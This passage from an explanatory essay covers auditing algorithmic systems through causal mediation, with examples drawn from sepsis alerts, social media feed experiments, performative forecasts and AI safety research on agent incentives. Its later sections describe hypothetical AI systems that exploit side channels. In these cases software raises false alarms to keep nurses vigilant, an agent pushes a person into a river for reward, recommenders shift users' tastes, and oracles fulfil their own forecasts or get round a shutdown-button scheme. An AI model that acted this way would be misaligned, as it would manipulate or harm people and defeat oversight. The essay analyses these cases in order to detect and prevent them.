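| Safety lead | 26.4 | 20.0 (10.8 to 30.8) | 1.5 | 1.7 (−0.2 to 3.6) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 0.9 (−6.0 to 6.9) | 5.3 | 0.1 (−1.3 to 1.2) |
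| Lead and document | 31.8 | 19.8 (11.4 to 30.4) | 8.5 | 2.0 (0.2 to 4.4) |

On the sepsis task, most of the gain from the safety lead appears to have come through the designed pathway. The document also helped, but very little of its effect came through testing, discovery or fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

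On the news task, none of the effects through the mediators was significant after correction for testing five kinds of team. Two of the intervals exclude zero, but the smallest corrected p-value was 0.055. Diffuse responsibility may still have done some harm there, since the interval for the single agent is consistent with up to 4.4 of the 12.4 points having come through the mediators. But the results suggest that most of the gap had another cause, which the three mediators didn't capture.

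Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the kinds of team at random, so the totals are causal effects. They note that the division of those totals is not causal, because they only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program. Among sepsis runs that were alike in team, model, testing and fixing, those in which an agent discovered harm scored 17.6 points lower. Noticing a fault presumably doesn't make a program worse. Agents can discover harm only if the program is doing harm, so the quality of an earlier draft affects both this mediator and the final score. The regression also assumes that a fix has the same effect on the score in every kind of team.

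### When the mediator is badly measured

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts of these runs and recorded the three mediators. It had each run's final score before it started. Its instructions were not to reason backwards from the score and to support each "yes" with a quotation, which should have limited the bias. But if it searched harder for a fix in runs that ended well, fixing would look more valuable than it was. Hiding the score from the annotator would remove this risk.

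Errors unrelated to the outcome cause a different bias, whose direction is easier to predict. Suppose the invented hospital infers vigilance from the number of checks in the nursing record, and that this inference is correct for 80% of patients with vigilant staff and 80% of patients without.

| | True vigilance | Vigilance in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Rise when the alert is switched on | 40 points | 24 points |
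| Apparent benefit with the alert running | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Fall in mortality through vigilance | 1.12 points | 0.39 points |
| Fall by other routes | 0.36 points | 1.09 points |

Because the record captures both the rise in vigilance and its benefit imprecisely, the analysis underestimates the side channel's effect and attributes the difference to "other routes". The designed pathway therefore seems to prevent 109 deaths among 10,000 patients instead of 36. Adding patients would narrow the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting the error.

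A developer therefore benefits from a poor measure of the side channel, and loses credit if the hospital records antibiotic times badly. The auditor can have somebody observe a random sample of patients directly and compare what they see with the record. If the record is right for 80% of each group, she can divide the recorded rise of 24 by 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 to get the true rise of 40. She can correct the apparent benefit in a similar way.

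### Shares with a small denominator

Many mediation analyses report the share mediated, which is the effect through the mediator divided by the total effect. For the single agent, Srinivasan and colleagues report 84% on the sepsis task and 16% on the news task. For the safety lead on the news task, the share is 111%, because the estimated effect is 1.7 points through the mediators and 1.5 in total. Both estimates are small and uncertain, so their ratio is almost meaningless.

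Results for individual models are even more erratic. On the sepsis task, teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.8 points lower with access to a group chat than without it. After adjustment for testing, discovery and fixing, the difference was 10.4 points. Access to the chat thus seems to have raised the score by 7.6 points through these mediators and lowered it by 10.4 points in other ways, and the published share of the effect that passed through the mediators is −270%. Etsy's result follows the same pattern, with a share of −125% through search clicks.

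Srinivasan and colleagues leave the share blank when the total is within 1 point of zero on the sepsis task or 5 points on the news task. A fixed cutoff is better than none, but whether a total is too small to divide by depends on its standard error. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting the two effects in points, each with its interval. If a buyer insists on a share, the auditor should bootstrap it and report its interval too. When the interval for the total includes zero, as in Etsy's test, the share has no useful confidence limits and the auditor should leave it out.

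## Effects that feed back through people and predictions

The comparisons so far have assumed that switching a system off restores the reference condition. Suppose that nurses in the invented hospital keep watching patients closely out of habit after the alert is gone. If the hospital tests the alert by switching it off for a month, mortality will rise from 9.92% to 10.20%, and the managers may conclude that the alert prevents 28 deaths among 10,000 patients. Compared with a ward that never had it, the alert prevents 148 deaths, but the test misses 120 of them because the nurses' habit continues to prevent those deaths while the alert is off.

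Some effects also loop back into the system. A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, and a social media feed that rewards angry posts will soon have more of them to rank.

### Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of the social media platform X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report paying US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, which was the default. The study could therefore test both switching the algorithm on and switching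 it off.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | Average share of priorities typical of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 37.8% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 42.5% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
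| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 44.3% |

Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout differed from the other groups. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved users 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction. The p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so even a reversal half the size of the first effect is unlikely. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

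Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of this. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% of posts compared with 14.6%) and more posts by political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%), but far fewer from news outlets. Some users followed the activists they came across. After that, the activists' posts would reach them on either feed:

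algorithm → newly followed accounts → later posts → opinions

The experiment provides good evidence for the first two arrows. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on it. The researchers could collect lists of followed accounts for only 2,387 participants across both groups. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on whom people followed. For a smaller sample, the researchers could record posts from both of a user's feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not.

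The last arrow is less certain because nobody randomised which accounts people followed. Users already moving to the right may have been more likely to follow conservative activists. The ratio check from the sepsis study also applies here. Unfavourable views of Zelensky rose by 7.4 percentage points, but the share of people following any conservative account rose by only 3.7 points. If the new followers explained the whole change, each would have to account for two changed opinions. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second leaves out people who already followed one such account and added more. Still, the algorithmic feed probably caused much of the change directly during the seven weeks, and the followed accounts may matter more afterwards.

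The experiment also never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same person. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the two groups to resemble each other barely changed the results, but people who like to control what they see might both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it. A follow-up could switch chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks and then return a random half of them to the chronological feed. With their consent, it could also restore the original list of followed accounts for some of those who return. If opinions moved back only among people whose lists were restored, the followed accounts would probably be why the effect persists.

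### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Attitudes also stayed the same when the researchers reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

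The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, for participants who had already used algorithmic feeds. Its results match those for the same kind of user on X, despite seeming to conflict with the X findings overall. The experiment can't show whether Meta's algorithms had already affected these participants or simply had less political influence than X's.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which removed both the ranking and the accounts they followed. Leaving reduced political polarisation in 2018. In 2020 it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts and gain free time, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the followed accounts. Also, not all effects on established users are hard to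 reverse. Another study of X found that moving hostile partisan posts up or down within the algorithmic feed changed how people felt about the other party.

Meta's reference condition also changed during the experiment. In November 2020 the company made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to push down untrustworthy election news on Facebook. Courthouse News reports an estimate that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. For part of the study, researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an emergency version of the algorithm. This casts more doubt on the finding about untrustworthy content than on the finding about attitudes.

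The most relevant result depends on the decision. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an Australian government move to make chronological feeds the default. The switch-off results are the closest evidence for existing users, who would keep the accounts they follow. For people who join later, the difference between the two groups that started on X's chronological feed is a better guide. Neither experiment shows how the posts themselves would change if a whole country changed its feeds.

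### Effects on what people post

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the messages available to everyone. An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds can't detect this, because both groups read posts by the same creators.

An invented example shows how much it can miss. Suppose 10% of posts are angry when everyone has a chronological feed. The algorithm doubles the share of angry posts a user sees. Creators notice that angry posts spread and write more of them, until 20% of all new posts are angry.

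| Your feed | Everyone else's feed | Angry posts you see |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 10% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 20% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 40% |

An experiment that moves a few users to the chronological feed measures the difference between the last two rows, which is 20 percentage points. The platform's full effect is 30 points. The experiment misses the other 10 points because they come from the creators' response, which is present in both arms and cancels out. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's outcome depends on the treatment other people get.

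There is some evidence that creators respond to rewards. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok*, interviews staff of the Spanish foundation Maldita.es, who found hundreds of accounts posting AI-generated videos of protests that never took place, supposedly in 18 countries. The account holders seemed to have no political motive. They wanted enough followers to join TikTok's revenue-sharing programme or to sell the accounts. However, Maldita had no comparison showing what these people would have posted without the payments or under a different ranking.

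Another loop runs between the algorithm and a single user. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 American users, whose algorithmic feeds amplified posts that clashed with the values they said they held. Ziv Epstein, a co-author of the study, suggests that the algorithm gives replies far more weight than likes. People reply to posts that make them angry, so the algorithm shows them more of those posts. An experiment that randomises individual users can capture this loop if it lasts long enough, because the loop stays within one account. The estimate may soon be out of date, though. X's former head of product says a July 2026 change to the ranking greatly reduced such content.

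To measure the creators' response, researchers have to change the feeds of a large part of the creators' audience. They could randomise whole communities, such as groups of users who mostly read each other, and vary the share of each community that gets the algorithmic feed. They could then compare users with chronological feeds across communities with different shares to measure the response, which cancels out in an ordinary experiment. With 10,000 users in each community and even a correlation of 0.001 between their outcomes, the study needs about 11 times as many users as one that randomises individuals.

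Randomising creators would be cheaper. A platform could spread the angry posts of randomly chosen creators less widely and see what they write next. This would show whether creators respond, but not how much their response changes what readers see. Creators may also copy rivals in the other group. A national change like the Australian one would affect creators and readers together, but researchers would have to separate its effects from everything else that happened in the country that year.

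Such experiments used to require a platform's cooperation. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that on open platforms such as Bluesky, independent researchers can build and modify the recommendation system themselves and test it on real users. This would help with the supply problem only if enough of a creator's audience used the experimental feed.

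### People who get used to an algorithm

Doctors and nurses also carry what they learn from one case to the next. Besides the immediate and habituation effects, Wang and Baiocchi define a skilling effect, which is the difference in decisions between people who have just lost the advice after having it on every earlier case and people who never had it. Worse decisions by the first group mean the algorithm has eroded their skill, and better decisions mean they have learned something.

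Neither the X experiment nor the Nairobi study of AI Consult measured this effect. The Nairobi clinicians who avoided mistakes before any warning appeared may have learned from earlier warnings, or they may have taken more care because they knew the software would check their work. If Penda withdrew the tool from randomly chosen clinicians, the extra care should fade but what they had learned should remain.

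Wang and Baiocchi recommend a stepped double wedge trial. Some clinicians have the advice throughout and some never do. Others start without it and get it at randomly staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. Each week, the researchers can then make four comparisons:

| Effect | Clinicians who | Compared with clinicians who |
|---|---|---|
| Total | have had the advice every week | have never had it |
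| Immediate | have it for the first time this week | have never had it |
| Habituation | have had it every week | have it for the first time this week |
| Skilling | lose it this week, having had it every week before | have never had it |

Because all the groups work in the same week, the comparisons aren't distorted by a winter surge in patients or by clinicians' growing experience, but each group has few clinicians. A trial with five periods has ten different schedules, so it needs at least ten clinicians and in practice many more. If a hospital only wants to know the total effect, it will get a more precise answer by giving half its clinicians the advice throughout and the other half none.

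Many trials instead flip a coin for every decision, which seems efficient because each clinician then works both with and without advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives the wrong total effect whenever results steadily improve or worsen with the number of earlier cases on which the clinician had advice. Suppose an alert raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points for a clinician who has never seen one, but by only 2 points for a clinician who has seen one on every case and is tired of them. Clinicians in the trial have seen alerts on about half their earlier cases, so if the benefit declines evenly, the trial will measure an effect of about 6 points, while the effect after full deployment will be 2 points.

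Learning can cause the opposite error. If alerts teach doctors to recognise sepsis by themselves, the doctors will also do better with patients whose alerts were withheld by coin flip. The difference between the two groups will then shrink, so the more doctors have learned from the alert, the less useful it will look.

The double wedge assumes that advice to one clinician does not affect another clinician's decisions, and that it affects a patient only through the decision about that patient. A sepsis alert on a shared display violates both assumptions, so the hospital would have to stagger the alert by ward instead of by clinician.

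### A forecast that makes itself accurate

Predictions can cause the outcomes they predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use an invented company whose investors and customers react to forecasts of its profit. Without a published forecast it earns 6, in millions of dollars, say. With one, it earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast:

profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast

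| Forecast | Profit if nobody sees the forecast | Profit if the forecast is public | Error of the public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 6 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 0 |

A forecast of 10.5 is exactly right, but only because publishing it adds 4.5 to the profit. The forecast of 6 looks worst, even though the company would make a profit of 6 if no forecast were published. An auditor who judged forecasters by their public record would prefer the one whose forecast helped cause the profit it predicted.

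When a system is meant to change the outcome it predicts, low accuracy can be a sign that it is working. For example, an alert that predicts death makes its own prediction wrong when it leads to life-saving treatment. But if engineers retrain the model on records that include the patients who were saved, it may classify similar patients as low-risk.

### Separating a prediction from its inputs

An auditor generally cannot find a prediction's effect by adding the prediction to a regression alongside the features the model used to calculate it. This is because a model without randomness always makes the same prediction for people with the same features. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), prove that in this case the prediction's effect cannot be identified without further assumptions.

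Suppose a bank gives each borrower a risk score equal to twice the number of payments they have missed, and charges more interest when the score is higher. The records show that the chance of default, in per cent, is three times the number of missed payments. At least two explanations fit:

- chance of default = missed payments + score
- chance of default = 3 × missed payments, with no effect of the score

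Both explanations put the risk for a borrower with five missed payments at 15%. But if the bank halves all its scores, the first explanation implies that this borrower's risk will fall to 10%, and the second that it will stay at 15%. No amount of data collected under the old score can show which is right, because every borrower in the records with five missed payments has a score of 10.

The simplest solution is to add some randomness to the score, so that similar borrowers get different ones. Regulation makes this difficult for lenders, since it would mean charging people randomly chosen interest rates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give two alternatives that work without randomness, if the effects of the features and the prediction simply add up:

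- The model is more complicated than the world. If scores rise with the square of missed payments, and risk would otherwise rise in a straight line, any curve in the default rate must come from the scores. This fails if the underlying risk is curved too.
- The prediction comes in steps. If the bank charges more above a cut-off, borrowers just below and just above it are nearly alike, and a jump in defaults at the cut-off shows the effect of the higher rate.

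The cut-off is especially useful for studying a sepsis alert, which fires when a patient's score passes a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are on the same ward, and the staff treating them are equally aware of the software. Comparing these patients therefore measures the effect of the alert itself, including any early fluids it prompts, while general vigilance stays at the level it has when the software is in use. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, who may benefit less than patients who are clearly septic.

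Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data with simulated effects of predictions added. When one of the conditions held, a regression that included the old predictions could estimate the effects of a new model. When none held, including the old predictions made the forecasts worse. Companies should therefore record every prediction, but they also need one of the conditions to hold. The analysis also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else or change that person's features.

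### Finding feedback with small amounts of noise

In large software systems, engineers may not know all the ways a prediction can affect later ones. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical search engine that predicts which results are news. It has learned that news gets many clicks. When it features a result as news, the result gets more clicks, so the engine then rates it as even more likely to be news. Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be similar even without this loop, so a correlation between them does not show that the loop exists.

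Wager and colleagues suggest adding a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. Nothing else can be related to that number, so if tomorrow's predictions vary with it, the system has feedback. In the simplest case, the strength of the feedback is the slope of a regression:

slope = covariance(tomorrow's prediction, noise) / variance(noise)

A slope of 0.2 means that raising today's prediction by 1 raises tomorrow's by 0.2. If *s* is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, *σ* that of the noise and *n* the number of predictions, the slope's standard error is about *s*/(*σ*√*n*). If *σ* is a tenth of *s* and *n* is 50,000, the standard error is 0.045, small enough to detect a slope of about 0.13 four times out of five. The auditor can reduce the standard error by first using today's prediction to account for some of the variance in tomorrow's. Accounting for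 three-quarters of that variance halves the standard error.

Their pilot study was less demanding than a live test. They took about 100,000 records from a real classifier at a search engine and used half of them to simulate feedback with their own rules. The method recovered the shape of this feedback fairly well, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions. The pilot shows that the method can find realistic feedback, but it did not measure how much feedback the search engine actually had.

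Adding noise lets the auditor detect feedback without guessing its route in advance or switching anything off. For the same reason, she can't use it to determine whether the feedback runs through the designed pathway or a side channel. It will also miss channels that don't depend on individual predictions. Nurses who are vigilant because software is monitoring the ward will be just as vigilant if every score is slightly wrong, so noise in the scores wouldn't reveal this effect.

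### Hiding a random share of predictions

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a more direct solution for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle sometimes has its answer hidden, at random. Nobody reads the hidden answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The oracle's reward is

reward = *E* × accuracy score

where *E* is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people could read it. Only hidden answers count, so the best strategy is to predict what will happen when nobody reads the answer. This is one of several training objectives that ignore a channel of influence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws it as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The oracle's reward depends only on the second, so the oracle gains nothing by making its prophecies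 fulfil themselves.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 invented companies that followed the profit rule above. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts were still wrong. For the company that earns 6 without a forecast, it would forecast 6, while the profit came to 7.8. The network was trained to predict profits when its forecasts are hidden, so these errors don't mean that training failed.

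An auditor can hide a randomly chosen subset of predictions even if the developer didn't train the system this way. A forecaster who always says 10.5 would have no error on published forecasts and an error of 4.5 on hidden ones. Average profit would also differ by 4.5 between published and hidden cases, and this difference is the total effect of publishing. This method is secret silent running applied to individual predictions, and hiding sepsis warnings this way carries the same risk to patients.

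The prediction must also have no influence in the hidden cases. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, point out that users who don't get an answer will probably ask again in other words, and the second answer may reveal what the first would have been. Using several oracles can also undo the protection. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the same company. Each assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that investors will read the other's, so each predicts 4.2 + 0.6 × the other's forecast. Both equations hold only when each forecast is 10.5, the self-fulfilling value that hiding the forecasts was meant to rule out.

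*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes hiding answers only inside the system's planning model, so users get every answer. But the system has no real cases of hidden answers to learn from, and its answers are only as good as its model of a world in which nobody reads them.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises the more basic objection that an answer about a world where nobody reads it describes the wrong world once somebody does. An investor who has read the forecast of 6 will want to know about the 7.8. Asking for a forecast that stays true once published doesn't solve the problem, because there may be several such forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a start-up has a 10% chance of success if the oracle announces 10%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%. An oracle that has to pick one of these forecasts therefore changes the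 start-up's chance of success by its choice.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values, chosen by a fixed rule that leaves it no discretion. In simple cases, the set runs from the value that would occur if the oracle gave no answer to the self-fulfilling value that its answers would approach if people asked again after each one. For the company, successive answers would be 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on, approaching 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

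## Testing whether the system exploits a side channel

The counterfactual oracle's published forecasts change profits, but the oracle earns no reward for that. For any system that affects the outcome through a side channel, auditors can likewise distinguish whether the effect is a by-product or the system behaves as it does because the channel raises its score.

In the invented hospital, the extra vigilance is probably a by-product. Engineers usually train a sepsis alert to predict which patients in old records had sepsis, and its warnings can't change those records. But suppose the vendor lets the software adjust its warnings by trial and error, and rewards it when fewer patients die. The software can warn only about likely cases, or it can add frequent warnings about doubtful ones. The doubtful warnings keep nurses vigilant, but they also distract doctors, which delays treatment for some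 real cases.

| Warnings | Early antibiotics | Vigilant staff | Mortality | Mortality if vigilance stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cases only | 60% | 60% | 9.92% | 9.92% |
| Likely and doubtful cases | 55% | 90% | 9.19% | 10.06% |

Trial and error will lead the software to issue the doubtful warnings. It would do better without them if its choice had no effect on vigilance, so it is exploiting the side channel. The hospital might not mind, since the doubtful warnings prevent another 73 deaths among 10,000 patients. But a hospital that agreed to tolerate some extra vigilance did not necessarily agree to software that raises false alarms to increase it. The benefit will also disappear if nurses learn to ignore the alarms.

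### Incentives in a causal graph

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs in which some nodes are the system's decisions and others are its utility, the quantity that training maximises. A policy is a rule that gives the system's decision in each situation. The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is a decision *d* such that

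E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*]

Both averages are taken over cases in which the system has the same information. *U* is the utility under the optimal policy. *U*(*X*(*d*)) is what the utility would be if *X* took the value that *d* would give it, while everything else followed from the system's actual decision. In Pearl's terms, the difference between the averages is a natural indirect effect through *X*. In the hospital, the optimal policy includes doubtful warnings and gives a mortality of 9.19%. If vigilance alone returned to the level it has when the software warns only about likely cases, mortality would be 10.06%. Because these figures differ, the software has an incentive to control vigilance.

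Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → *X* → utility

The test uses only the causal graph, so it needs no data. A missing path rules out an incentive, but finding a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effect along it may be zero. The graph also can't show how strong an incentive is, and the test is only as reliable as the auditor's knowledge of which arrows belong in the graph.

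For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks can influence them by changing the user's opinions (posts → user's opinions → clicks). It may therefore learn to show posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate, fixed model of the user's original preferences. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the recommender's reward, provided that the model's training data don't already include the effects of earlier posts.

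### Incentives and reasons

Incentives are defined for optimal policies, and a trained system may not have found one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead defines intention in terms of the policy an agent actually follows. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

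Formally, let *π* be the agent's policy and *π*′ an alternative. The agent intends a set of outcomes *Y* if

E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π*′, with *Y* as it would be under *π*]

and no smaller set would do. The condition about smaller sets keeps side effects out. The full definition also limits the guarantee to the circumstances in which the agent's action makes the difference.

This resembles the test we used for developers, where we checked whether the plan would have failed without the effect. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) traces that "test of failure" to the legal philosopher Duff and considers how far such definitions fit software. Ward and colleagues supply the outcome in advance, rather than removing it as Duff does, and check whether the action still has a purpose. Their test is easier to try on a machine.

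The graphical test for intention is the same as for a control incentive, but Ward and colleagues also give a test for intention that uses behaviour alone, in which the observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the system's policy changes. They prove that this behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the system always adapts optimally and abandons its usual policy only when it gains by doing so.

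Researchers applied this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they placed it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent kept going right. Supplying the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for that behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course in the same test.

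### Training a system to ignore a channel

If a channel's payoff can shape behaviour, a developer may want to remove the payoff. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah proposed a general way to maximise a quantity while ignoring effects through one variable, *B*. If *d* is the system's usual mix of actions, a candidate mix *d*′ gets the score

E[*U*], where *B* responds to an action drawn from *d*, and the outcome responds to *B* and to a separate action drawn from *d*′

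The system has reached a solution when no candidate scores higher than *d*. *B* then behaves as it really does under the system's usual conduct, but changing *B* doesn't raise any candidate's score.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a simpler version, in which *B* follows from a baseline mix of actions chosen in advance. Taylor objected that this baseline may be unrealistic. Suppose *B* is whether people press a shutdown button, and the baseline consists of random actions that would never lead anyone to press it. The system would then plan as if the button were never pressed, and would not look at it.

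Another commenter later noticed that the system could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. An unpressed button then implies a winning ticket, so if the calculation fixes the chance of an unpressed button at 50%, the system will treat its chance of winning as 50% too. This loophole exists because the simpler version conditions on the button's state, as if observing it. Taylor and Olah's formula instead sets the button's state from outside, which has no effect on the lottery.

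The 2022 paper on path-specific objectives by Farquhar and colleagues extends the idea to systems that act over many steps. It calls part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because the designer may have no defensible ranking of beliefs to put into a reward, and a system that benefits from changing them could do a lot of damage. The difficulty can also be legal, as with a share price that a trading system must not manipulate, or practical, as when a system could alter the mechanism that would punish it.

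If *Z* is the delicate variable, *a* the action under consideration and *ā* a default action, the path-specific objective is, up to a constant,

score of *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))

The action has its usual effects on everything else, but *Z* develops as it would have done after the default action. This has the same form as *Y*(1, *V*(0)), the first term of a natural effect, except that it is now a training target instead of a measurement. The designer has to choose where the values of *Z* come from:

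| Values for the delicate variable | How the designer gets them | When this works | Example for staff vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | Simulate what would happen under a policy that people trust | The simulator covers the whole system | Vigilance as it would develop with warnings about likely cases only |
| Natural drift | Apply a rule for how the variable changes by itself | The usual trend is known | Vigilance that fades at a known rate after a training course |
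| Frozen state | Keep the present value | Little change is likely | Vigilance as it is today |

The baseline policy is the most principled choice, and the other two are approximations. In every case, the values must not depend on the action the system is considering, because that dependence would bring the incentive back.

### Pushing a person off the path

For example, suppose an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short route.

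An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent computes its score as if the person stayed where they were, so it gains nothing by pushing. It takes the long way and earns 1. Judged by the reward alone, it looks ten times worse. But the designer left out a penalty of 11 for pushing. With that penalty included, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent still scores 1.

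The designer could simply have added that penalty here. The method is for cases where nobody knows how to write one.

An agent can respond to a delicate variable, such as the person's position, without trying to control it. If the person falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version that took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by mistake. It then used the open path, and earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty.

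### Recommendations that change tastes anyway

In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more loyal to the site, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst, which rewarded recommenders for making their users' tastes more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may earn loyalty through good service.

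Over 100 repetitions, all three ways of fixing preferences slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it, and the baseline policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it repeatedly shows users the same topics, whether or not it is rewarded for changing their tastes.

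Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with software that asks users to type a folder's name before deleting it, which prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A variable with similar protection is safe from a system that has no reason to attack it, but users' tastes in the simulation had no such protection. A single harmful by-product shows that a variable is unstable, but no one knows how to prove that one is stable.

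For unstable variables, the designer can limit how much the system changes them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing people's preferences under the system with their preferences under a baseline policy, and capping the shift both at each step and in total. The caps cover unintended shifts as well as manipulation, but someone has to measure preferences and decide how much change is acceptable.

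### The frozen-channel replay test

An auditor can use these ideas to test an existing system by running it in two copies of a simulator that start from the same state. In one copy, the system's actions affect the side channel as usual. In the other, the channel follows values that the system's actions can't change, taken from a baseline policy, natural drift or a frozen state. If the system makes different choices in the two copies, the channel's payoff was influencing its behaviour.

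The hospital's trial-and-error software would send doubtful warnings in the ordinary copy and stop sending them in the copy where vigilance stays at 60%. Software that made staff vigilant only as a by-product would send the same warnings in both copies.

The channel must have the same value in both copies whenever the auditor compares their choices. The ice-cream agent acts differently when the person is in the river, but this shows only that it notices where the person is. The test should remove the system's power to change the channel without changing anything the system currently observes.

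Second, the test must let the system adapt. Software that learned to send doubtful warnings last year may keep sending them after they stop increasing its reward, simply because its policy is fixed. The auditor would see no change in behavior and might wrongly conclude that the system doesn't exploit the channel. She should retrain the system from the same starting point in both copies or, if it adapts while running, run it long enough for its behavior to adjust to the loss of reward.

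A null result can mislead even when the system adapts perfectly. Suppose the hospital's software can only switch the original alert on or off. With vigilance frozen at 60%, mortality is 9.92% with the alert on and 10.20% with it off, so the software leaves it on in both copies. Yet most of its reward comes through vigilance. The test misses this influence because the extra antibiotics are enough to justify the same choice. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the software intends both effects, because switching the alert off becomes just as good only if both are guaranteed. The auditor can look for such cases by freezing several channels together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and Ward and colleagues accept that nobody can check all of them for a real system.

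A null result also does not rule out exploitation of channels missing from the simulator, or harm that the system causes as a by-product. If the system's choices vary at random, the auditor needs enough runs to tell a real difference from noise.

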